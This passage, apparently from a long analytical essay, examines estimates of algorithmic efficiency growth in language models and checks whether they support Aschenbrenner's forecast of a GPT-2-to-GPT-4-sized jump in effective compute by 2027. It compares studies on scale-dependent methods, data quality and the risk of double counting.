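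Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and attributed it to the small models in their data. Over most of the range their data covers, curves with the two coefficients have similar slopes. They had also left out the irreducible loss, E, but including it barely changed their coefficients. Anson Ho surveyed the evidence for rapid progress in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 and conceded that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought efficiency was probably improving several times a year, because different methods all pointed to rapid progress.

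A full ninefold error is hard to reconcile with simpler comparisons. If efficiency grew 1.1 times a year, four years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given result by only about a third. But Ho and colleagues compared GPT-2 with later models that matched its score and found that the compute required had halved about every 6 months. For Megatron-LM, a 2019 Nvidia model, the figure was about every 15 months. In a more recent example from Ho's survey, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI converts the difference into an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. These comparisons have their own biases, but they do not depend on the coefficient that Whitfill disputes.

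### Comparing models built to the same recipe

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers control compute or algorithms directly. A family of models that one developer trained at several sizes, with the same algorithms and data, comes close to such an experiment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used three generations of Meta's Llama models this way.

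They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by fitting their results on 38 benchmarks together, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then assumed a straight-line relationship:

**Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the capability that a given proportional increase in compute brings, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in the same family share the same b, so the slope of a line through them gives k. The average slope across the three families was 0.168. With k fixed, the researchers calculated b for every other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The final step is again a time coefficient divided by a scale coefficient:

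0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77, and e^1.77 ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year, or 0.77 OOMs. That is faster than Aschenbrenner assumed, but the estimate is based on only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold one. Together, the intervals for the three families range from 1 to 50 times a year.

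The estimate is so sensitive to k because k enters it twice. When k is low, compute explains less of the growth in capability, so algorithms explain more. Matching any given gain with compute alone would also take much more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the low slope for Llama 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried estimating k from all the models with known compute, whatever their recipe. This gave an efficiency gain of 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, depending on which models they used to track b. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope in this version is probably too steep and the estimates are probably too low. Fitting compute and release date together gave 20 times a year. The same dataset can therefore support estimates from about 3 to 20 times a year, depending on how the analyst separates growth in compute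 from improvement in methods.

### Following a fixed level of capability

Another method, which doesn't use the slope, is to pick a level of capability, find the first model to reach it, and then look for later models that reach it with less and less compute. A line fitted through these models shows how fast the required compute is falling. When Ho, Denain and colleagues did this for ten overlapping bands of capability, the median reduction was about 10-fold a year, but individual bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

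Each band contains so few models that accidents of timing can greatly affect the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction in one month, compounded over a year, would be a reduction of 5¹², or about 244 million times. The researchers therefore treated the method as a rough check on their main result.

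Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, mainly measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls, which Scher considers the most intuitive approach. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. The median fall in required compute across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was 57-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year.

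A reader objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had skewed the result because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks.

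Even if these figures are right, they measure catch-up progress, whereas forecasting the best models in 2027, as Aschenbrenner does, requires the rate of progress at the frontier. Scher distinguishes the two. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, and it may well be faster, because a developer that is catching up can distil a stronger model and already knows that the capability is achievable.

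Some of the compute apparently saved in training is also offset by extra compute when the model is used. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. But it is a reasoning model that generates many more tokens for each answer, and it costs more to run despite being smaller.

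### What falling prices measure

Aschenbrenner also inferred efficiency gains from the falling price of using AI models. These prices are public, but they reflect the cost of inference, while his forecast depends on the efficiency of training. A developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, by training a small model on far more text than usual.

Raw prices also fall for reasons unrelated to algorithms, such as cheaper chips and competition between sellers. According to figures that Scher collected, the price per token for a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9, 40 or 900 times a year, depending on the level. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark, which allows for models that use more tokens, and found that it fell by 5 to 10 times a year. They then looked only at models with downloadable weights, to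 limit the effect of competition, and divided out the improvement in hardware, which left a fall of about 3 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the exact figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, for a test of graduate-level science questions.

Tadepalli uses this as the primary estimate because the paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, which depends on inference. Pooling it with Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, the ImageNet estimate and a much lower figure from experiments gives about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

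The price-based rate is close to the standard estimate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists both alongside a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three imply halving times of 7½, 8 and 6 months. But the first is for running models, the second is for pretraining them, and the third is a guess, so their agreement supports a rate of 3 to 4 times a year less strongly than it seems to.

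### Post-training and the range of estimates

None of these studies fully captures post-training. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper deliberately left it out. Later studies include some of its benefits because they score finished models, but developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it for anyone to fit a reliable trend. Ho's survey for Epoch AI lists the few figures available. The gains from individual post-training techniques have typically been equivalent to using 5 to 30 times more training compute, and those from early reasoning models were equivalent to about 10 times more on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has informally suggested a threefold gain each year, without giving its reasoning.

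The survey also reports that, with updated data, Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate stays at about 3 times a year, but its 95% interval widens to between 1.5 and 64. Whitfill found a bug in the original code, though fixing it changed little. A 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured progress by the length of tasks that models can complete and also arrived at 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. Across the studies in the survey, the error bars span roughly 1.1 to 300 times a year.

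Ho's best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Training models to do well on benchmarks could inflate such estimates, and Ho makes a small allowance for this. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing models' scores on benchmarks that leading developers report with their scores on benchmarks that those developers don't report. Models did better on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was equivalent to less than a quarter of a year's progress and could easily have been due to chance.

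In OOMs, Ho's best guess is twice Aschenbrenner's rate, partly because Aschenbrenner counts changes such as step-by-step reasoning separately, as "unhobbling". Adding all of Ho's figure to Aschenbrenner's forecast would therefore count some gains twice. The estimates that mainly reflect pretraining are more comparable to Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOMs. Most of their central values fall between 0.4 and 0.8, so his rate is reasonable and possibly low, but the intervals are too wide to rule out half or double that rate.

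The table gives each estimate as a yearly factor and in OOMs. Ranges are the studies' own intervals unless the table says otherwise.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly factor | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Compute to match AlexNet on ImageNet | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | ImageNet, statistical model | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.90) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language model pretraining, original interval | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.80) |
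| The same, with updated data | Language model pretraining | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 0.48 (0.18 to 1.8) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Length of tasks completed | 3 (2 to 40) | 0.48 (0.30 to 1.6) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Capability, slope from Llama families | 6 (1 to 50) | 0.77 (0 to 1.7) |
| The same | Capability, slope from all models | 2.7 to 3.5 (central values) | 0.43 to 0.54 |
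| The same | Capability, compute and date fitted together | 20 (7 to 40) | 1.3 (0.85 to 1.6) |
| The same | Fixed capability levels | 10 (2 to 400 across levels) | 1.0 (0.30 to 2.6) |
| Scher, 2025 | Fixed capability levels, catch-up | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | 1.2 or 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Price of use, excluding hardware gains | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 0.51 (0.19 to 0.83) |

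## Whether efficiency gains come from new algorithms, better data or scale itself

Every rate in that table is in OOMs per year, and Aschenbrenner adds his to the growth in training compute as if the two were independent. That makes sense if a method that halves the compute needed for a small model does the same for a huge one, and if researchers would keep finding such methods at the same pace even after training runs stopped growing. Recent experiments cast doubt on both conditions and suggest that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better training data.

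### Methods whose advantage grows with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for the decade to 2023 back to particular inventions. They treat the compute multiplier as a function of compute instead of a single number:

**f(C) = C ÷ the compute that the new method needs to match the old method at C**

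If f(C) is 2 at every scale, the new method halves the compute needed, and a forecaster can add a fixed 0.3 OOMs. If f(C) rises with C, the method is scale-dependent, and a forecaster can state its gain only for a training run of a given size.

The first experiments were ablations on a tiny model of 3.6 million parameters. In an ablation, researchers remove one improvement from a model, retrain it and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Most improvements had small effects. A newer way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule by less than 1.05.

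Multiplying the gains from individual changes also overstated their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, with an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time. The separate efficiency gains multiplied to 21.7 times (1.3 OOMs), but the measured gain was 7.9 times (0.9 OOMs). The gap was similar when they reverted four components of a modern Transformer to their 2017 versions, with a product of 3.55 and a measured gain of 1.33. They think this is because the parts of a design suit one another. Swapping one old part into a modern model does extra damage because it doesn't fit the rest, and the ablation attributes all of that damage to the one part.

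That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The removable part of the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs, −0.089 for a Transformer with 2017 components and −0.093 for a modern one. These exponents look close, but the difference compounds. When a 2017-style Transformer gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs about 21 times more to keep up:

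10^(0.089 ÷ 0.067) = 10^1.33 ≈ 21

The Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, even without new algorithms. The two Transformers have nearly the same scaling exponent, so the newer components add a gain that stays roughly constant as compute grows.

The other scale-dependent change is a correction that DeepMind published in 2022. Developers following OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, a mistake that costs more as runs grow. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they assign to the 2023 frontier, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total like this:

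| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | OOMs | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 2.5 | Yes |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 0.6 | Yes |
| Everything else they count | 2.6 times | 0.4 | Treated as constant |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 3.5 | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total, equivalent to 2.1 times a year, is smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure by a factor of 6.5. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over the whole period might be 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips.

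### How far the curves stretch

The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Anson Ho responds to the paper, notes that the LSTM runs stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOP. The reconstruction extends the LSTM curve by about five OOMs, and GPT-4 lies another three beyond that. Small errors in the exponents matter a great deal over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the fit at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Letting the whole curve shift widened the range to between 17 and about 2 million. Both ranges include Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and would include almost any other published estimate.

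LSTMs might also scale better than these runs suggest, because researchers spent years learning how to tune large Transformers and never did the same for LSTMs. 3.6 million parameters may also be too few to show what the newer components can do. A commenter on the essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* pointed out that a public project to train a 124-million-parameter model faster got roughly a tenfold gain from much the same improvements.

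Other work supports the general finding, though not the exact numbers. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted inventions into compute-dependent and compute-independent, then tested some of each on two sizes of small model. The compute-independent inventions gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while the compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and gave the larger one roughly no net gain. The paper also uses published translation results to estimate the Transformer's advantage at 20 to 50 times.

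Scale dependence may be stronger than the reconstruction implies. The reconstruction counts mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain keeps growing with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one putting the gain at 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 times at 10²⁰.

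### One set of models, two rates of progress

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer that trains a series of models using the same recipe, a modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts, and changes only the amount of compute. The recipe's advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays twofold, a growth rate of zero. The table covers three years of the series, with an arbitrary starting advantage of 1,000.

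| | Advantage over an LSTM | Advantage over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 times | 2 times |
| After 1 year | 1,630 times | 2 times |
| After 2 years | 2,660 times | 2 times |
| After 3 years | 4,330 times | 2 times |

The 63% comes entirely from the growth in compute. The exponents above imply that each OOM of compute adds about 0.33 OOMs to the Transformer's advantage. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 OOMs, the advantage grows by 0.33 × 0.65 = 0.21 OOMs a year, a factor of 1.63.

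Aschenbrenner's baseline matters for the same reason. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so a forecaster who measures effective compute in terms of GPT-2's methods cannot count the switch from LSTMs, which makes up 2.5 of the 3.5 OOMs in the reconstruction. The rebalancing of 2022 does count, because it came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Forethought estimates its gain at tenfold or more in the largest runs. But developers can make that correction only once. A forecaster who measured everything against LSTMs instead would include the Transformer's growing advantage in both the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump and the next one. But this part of the efficiency term would then be a third of an OOM for every OOM of compute, so it would add no information beyond the compute figures.

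It is unclear how much of Ho and colleagues' estimate is an artefact of this kind. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the estimate draws on many models from after 2018, trained at different dates with different amounts of compute. The commenter is right that, in principle, the method should have found no progress if later models had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. But compute and date rise together in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate, as the commenter acknowledged. Ho has since accepted that scaling up a few inventions probably produced a large share of the measured gains, but doubts that scale dependence explains all of them.

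### The case for data

The LSTM experiments measure loss on a fixed body of text, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets. Developers care more about whether a model can write code or answer questions, and the choice of training data matters much more for those abilities than for loss.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that improvements in data account for most of the progress credited to algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and contains a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages and probably knows more about obscure material that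 benchmarks don't cover, such as forum posts from 2008. Developers also pay heavily for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the main suppliers of expert-written examples, each had revenues of around $1 billion, mostly from big AI labs as far as Millidge can tell.

This argument was based on experience, not measurements, and Millidge suggested testing it by training old and new model recipes on old and new datasets, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from. An experiment published in September 2026 came close to running this test. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as a sign that newer datasets could matter more. It used one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. The experimenters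 trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At the largest budget, six years of better data had the same effect as 12.0 times as much compute (1.51 times a year), and six years of better model recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times as much (1.24 times a year). Updating both the recipe and the data from 2019 to 2025 gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or 0.2 OOMs a year, less than half of Aschenbrenner's rate.

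The joint gain is also smaller than the product of the separate gains. At 1.57 times a year, the joint gain compounds to about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains multiply to 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). The experimenters concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, however, the joint gain is about a third of the product, and the Transformer's components showed a similar shortfall in the ablations. Benchmark noise could explain some of the difference, but this is a second case in which adding separate OOMs gives too large a total.

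GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Many changes to model recipes are meant to keep huge runs stable or to let models handle long documents, and small runs benefit little from either. The experiment also covers only pretraining on public web text, so it leaves out all of post-training, as well as the synthetic data and paid expert work that Millidge emphasises. It therefore probably understates progress at the frontier, and it may understate the contribution of recipes most.

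It may also overstate the value of filtering. Bad text hurts a small model more than a large one, because the small model has less capacity to spare. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on raw samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and on filtered versions of those samples. With little compute, models trained on the filtered text did better. On the smallest sample, though, models that had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough did better when trained on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of it. Large enough models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order.

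The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly as the archive grows. For a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project a threshold of about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. No developer will reach that by 2027, so filtering should remain useful throughout Aschenbrenner's forecast period. But the multiplier from filtering probably shrinks as training runs grow, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases.

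### Byrnes's audit and the charge of double counting

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes goes through the known inventions one at a time and reaches a similarly low figure for algorithms in the narrow sense. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer and good settings for it, have raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of two or three for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5 for the components in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, and perhaps two for newer tricks. He treats better data and methods for handling long documents separately. He also sets apart changes such as reasoning training, which he thinks do not fit on an efficiency scale.

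A reader replied with many techniques from recent Chinese models that neither Byrnes nor Gundlach and colleagues had counted. The reader said that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, gives about a twofold gain by itself. One of Gundlach's co-authors answered that their study stops in 2023 and that they consider the later inventions important. Byrnes added some of the techniques and raised his estimate from between 3 and 5 times to 10 times. The revision shows how uncertain the estimate is, and Byrnes says that he has no experience of training language models. Still, the new estimate is close to the 24% a year that the September experiment found for model recipes.

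Byrnes also thinks that Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year involves double counting. He reads the surrounding passage as implying a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, and he cannot find inventions that add up to that much. He suspects that Amodei includes engineering work that already appears in the compute figures. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40% until its engineers restore it to 60%. People inside the company see a 1.5-fold gain from better software, while outsiders see only more compute at the same utilisation. A forecaster who uses the outside figure for compute growth and the inside figure for efficiency counts the repair twice. The same thing can happen when a new chip handles lower-precision numbers and engineers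 adapt the training software to use them.

The charge is plausible but unproven. Readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be faster than the average over seven years, and that many people take compute multipliers to include better data. Published utilisation figures for large runs have stayed between 30% and 55% since 2019, which fits Byrnes's picture of engineers working hard just to keep utilisation from falling. The problem affects only forecasters who borrow a rate like Amodei's. Epoch AI's efficiency estimates compare models by the FLOP used in training, so higher utilisation appears only in the compute term.

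As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price has fallen 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
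| Better data | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

The first and third rows belong with compute in Aschenbrenner's scheme. The other two multiply to 40, or 1.7 times a year, which is near the joint rate in the September experiment. But Byrnes chose the factors to reach 600, so the check shows only that his account is possible, and a different split could fit the same total. The check also concerns a model with GPT-2's ability, so it provides little evidence of how cheaply a developer could now reproduce GPT-4.

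### If compute slows down

If efficiency gains come largely from scale-dependent methods, slower compute growth reduces both terms of the forecast, compute and efficiency. With compute growing 0.65 OOMs a year and each OOM adding 0.33 OOMs of efficiency, effective compute grows by 0.86 OOMs a year. Halving compute growth also halves the efficiency gain, so the total drops to 0.43. A forecaster who treated the 0.21 OOMs of efficiency as a separate trend would still expect 0.54.

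Forethought used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate how much efficiency gains depended on growing compute. It estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed scale would have come from the switch to Transformers.

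Compute also affects algorithmic efficiency because researchers need it for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model of this effect, in which the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. The paper applies the model to the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025, so the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts the first one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

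The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Two quantities that both grow steadily will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. The model also treats experimental compute as the only input to research, so it assumes that AI researchers could not speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested one of the model's predictions on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found reasonable agreement, but they do not consider this decisive.

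Some independent evidence supports the idea that research needs large experiments. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson describes work by his group at the University of Chicago, which found that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. Reinforcement learning may work the same way. Forethought notes that a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reinforce its successes, so the technique does little for very small models.

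Recent progress is harder to explain if efficiency gains depend strongly on scale. The largest training runs have grown more slowly since GPT-4 than before it, so gains that depend on scale should have slowed too. But Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation.

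If data is the main source of progress, automation could keep efficiency growing even while compute grows more slowly. Much of the work on datasets is trial and error. A researcher changes a filter or adds a new source, trains a small model and compares the scores, which an AI agent could do thousands of times. A commenter on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* says that companies identify a valuable skill their models lack, build training tasks for it and include those tasks in the next run, and that they are already beginning to automate each step. Ho similarly raises the possibility of AI systems rapidly improving themselves just by building better practice environments, although he thinks compute shortages will probably prevent the most extreme accelerations.

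This would weaken the link between the two terms but not remove it. Filtering the same web pages more cleverly can only help so much, so automated researchers would have to create good new data, and the September experiment did not test whether they can. Mohri and colleagues also found that the best dataset for a small model may be the wrong one for a large model. Automated researchers would need large training runs to check for this, however many agents were available to design the data.

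## Adding the two: the forecast for 2027 and the count so far

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner adds compute and efficiency gains twice, once from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and once from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. All figures are in OOMs.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess about 2 |
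| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

The totals add the two low ends together and the two high ends together, which gives the widest possible range. The range for the years to 2027 starts 1.5 OOMs below the range for the earlier jump. If both inputs were at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's ranges, the gain by 2027 would be only about two-thirds of the smallest estimate of the earlier jump.

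The figure for past efficiency is the least certain of the four. Four years at 0.5 OOMs a year would give 2 OOMs. Aschenbrenner lowers the bottom of the range to 1 because GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2, and OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, so perhaps only two years of new methods went into it.

Aschenbrenner also makes a rough check from prices, which he calls very naive. OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at release as it had for GPT-3. Under the scaling laws of 2022, a model's size grows by half as many OOMs as its effective compute, and the cost of running a model roughly follows its size. The flat price therefore suggests that better algorithms offset the growth in size, and so supplied half of the OOMs between the two models. Compute supplied 1.5 to 2 OOMs, so better algorithms would have supplied 1.5 to 2 as well.

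### Why the best guess is 5 and not 4

The two headline rates, 0.5 OOMs a year each, add up to 4 OOMs over four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess is 5, but he does not show how he gets it. His best guess for efficiency is 2 OOMs, which matches the headline rate, so compute has to supply the other 3, the top of his range for it. He thought 2 OOMs of compute very likely, with a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He called 3 only plausible, since it would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more, which Microsoft and OpenAI were rumoured to be planning.

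Two readings are more charitable. He may have taken the middle of the compute range, 2.5, and rounded the total of 4.5 up. Or he may have counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, which is 4.8 years and gives 4.8 OOMs at one OOM a year. That would explain the total, except that he used four years when he worked out the efficiency figure.

The missing OOM is a factor of ten, and the claim of a second jump depends on it. A total of 5 OOMs is within the estimated range for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but a total of 4 is below even the lowest estimate. Epoch AI later halved its figure for GPT-2, which puts the compute in that jump at 4.0 OOMs and the whole jump at 5 to 6. The best guess only just reaches the bottom of that range.

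### Training GPT-4 in a minute

To convey the size of the increase, Aschenbrenner supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train and says that a leading lab in 2027 will be able to train a GPT-4-level model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this would require an increase of 5.1 OOMs. With his best guess of 5 OOMs, training would take 1.3 minutes, and with 4 it would take 13 minutes.

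The claim also assumes that the 2027 run, like GPT-4's, lasts three months. Training compute grows partly through longer runs, which add FLOP without making the cluster faster. If the 2027 run took six months, its cluster would need 2.6 minutes to train a GPT-4-level model. A lab also couldn't literally train a model that fast, because each adjustment to a model's parameters builds on the one before, and beyond some point more chips cannot shorten the sequence. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this in a footnote, suggesting that 1,440 such models in a day might be closer to the truth.

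### The same sum with other rates

The next table repeats the four-year sum with compute growing at 0.5 OOMs a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, or at 0.7, as Epoch AI estimates. The efficiency rates come from the studies in the two sections on efficiency. The last column shows the total for the four years before GPT-4, using each efficiency rate and the 4.0 OOMs of compute from Epoch AI's revised figures.

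| Efficiency rate | OOMs a year | Total after GPT-4, compute at 0.5 | Total after GPT-4, compute at 0.7 | GPT-2 to GPT-4 at the same efficiency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's correction | 0.05 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| The September 2026 experiment on public recipes and datasets | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction | 0.32 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 0.43 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
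| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The totals after GPT-4 range from about 2 to about 7 OOMs, mostly because the efficiency rates differ. Changing the compute rate moves the total by 0.8 OOMs, while going from the lowest efficiency rate to the highest moves it by 3.8. Much of that 3.8 comes from the two extreme rates. Among the three middle rates, the choice of efficiency rate matters about as much as the choice of compute rate.

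The five efficiency rates in the table measure different things. Ho's best guess includes post-training, so the totals of 6.0 and 6.8 are not comparable with Aschenbrenner's 5. Gundlach and colleagues' rate comes mostly from the switch to Transformers, so projecting it past 2023 assumes there will be more inventions of similar value.

The September experiment's rate comes from small runs, and the rate for large runs could be quite different. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. The same technique would then count as 0.04 OOMs at the smaller scale and 0.6 at the larger, and the larger figure is the relevant one for forecasting frontier models.

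The last column matters more to the forecast than the spread does. Over equal periods, a higher efficiency rate adds as many OOMs to the earlier jump as to the growth after GPT-4, so the gap between them stays the same. The gap comes from compute, which grew by 4 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In the next four years it would grow by only 2 OOMs at 0.5 a year, or 2.8 at 0.7. Growth after GPT-4 therefore falls short of the earlier jump by 2.0 or 1.2 OOMs.

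Counting the full 4.8 years to the end of 2027 raises the total to 5.4 orders of magnitude, close to the 5.7 for the earlier jump, if compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and efficiency by Ho and colleagues' 0.43. If compute grows by 0.5 a year, the total is only 4.5.

If only two years of new methods went into GPT-4, as Aschenbrenner argues, the earlier jump shrinks to 4.9 orders of magnitude, which would close the gap at the faster compute rate. But his argument rests partly on the delay between pretraining and release, and a model released at the end of 2027 will also have a delay. The other part of his argument, that GPT-3 used few new methods, is stronger. A second jump by 2027 therefore requires either fast growth in compute or efficiency gains that arrive faster after GPT-4 than before it.

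### The count to December 2026

By December 2026, 3.7 years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner's headline rates would have added 1.85 OOMs each of compute and efficiency. Earlier estimates put the largest training run 1.4 to 1.8 OOMs above GPT-4. The newest figures fit that range, although they show that some of the best models need little compute.

The highest recent figure is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ calculations, which would put the model about 1.7 OOMs above GPT-4. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, had speculated from Anthropic's overall compute supply that its Mythos model took a similar amount.

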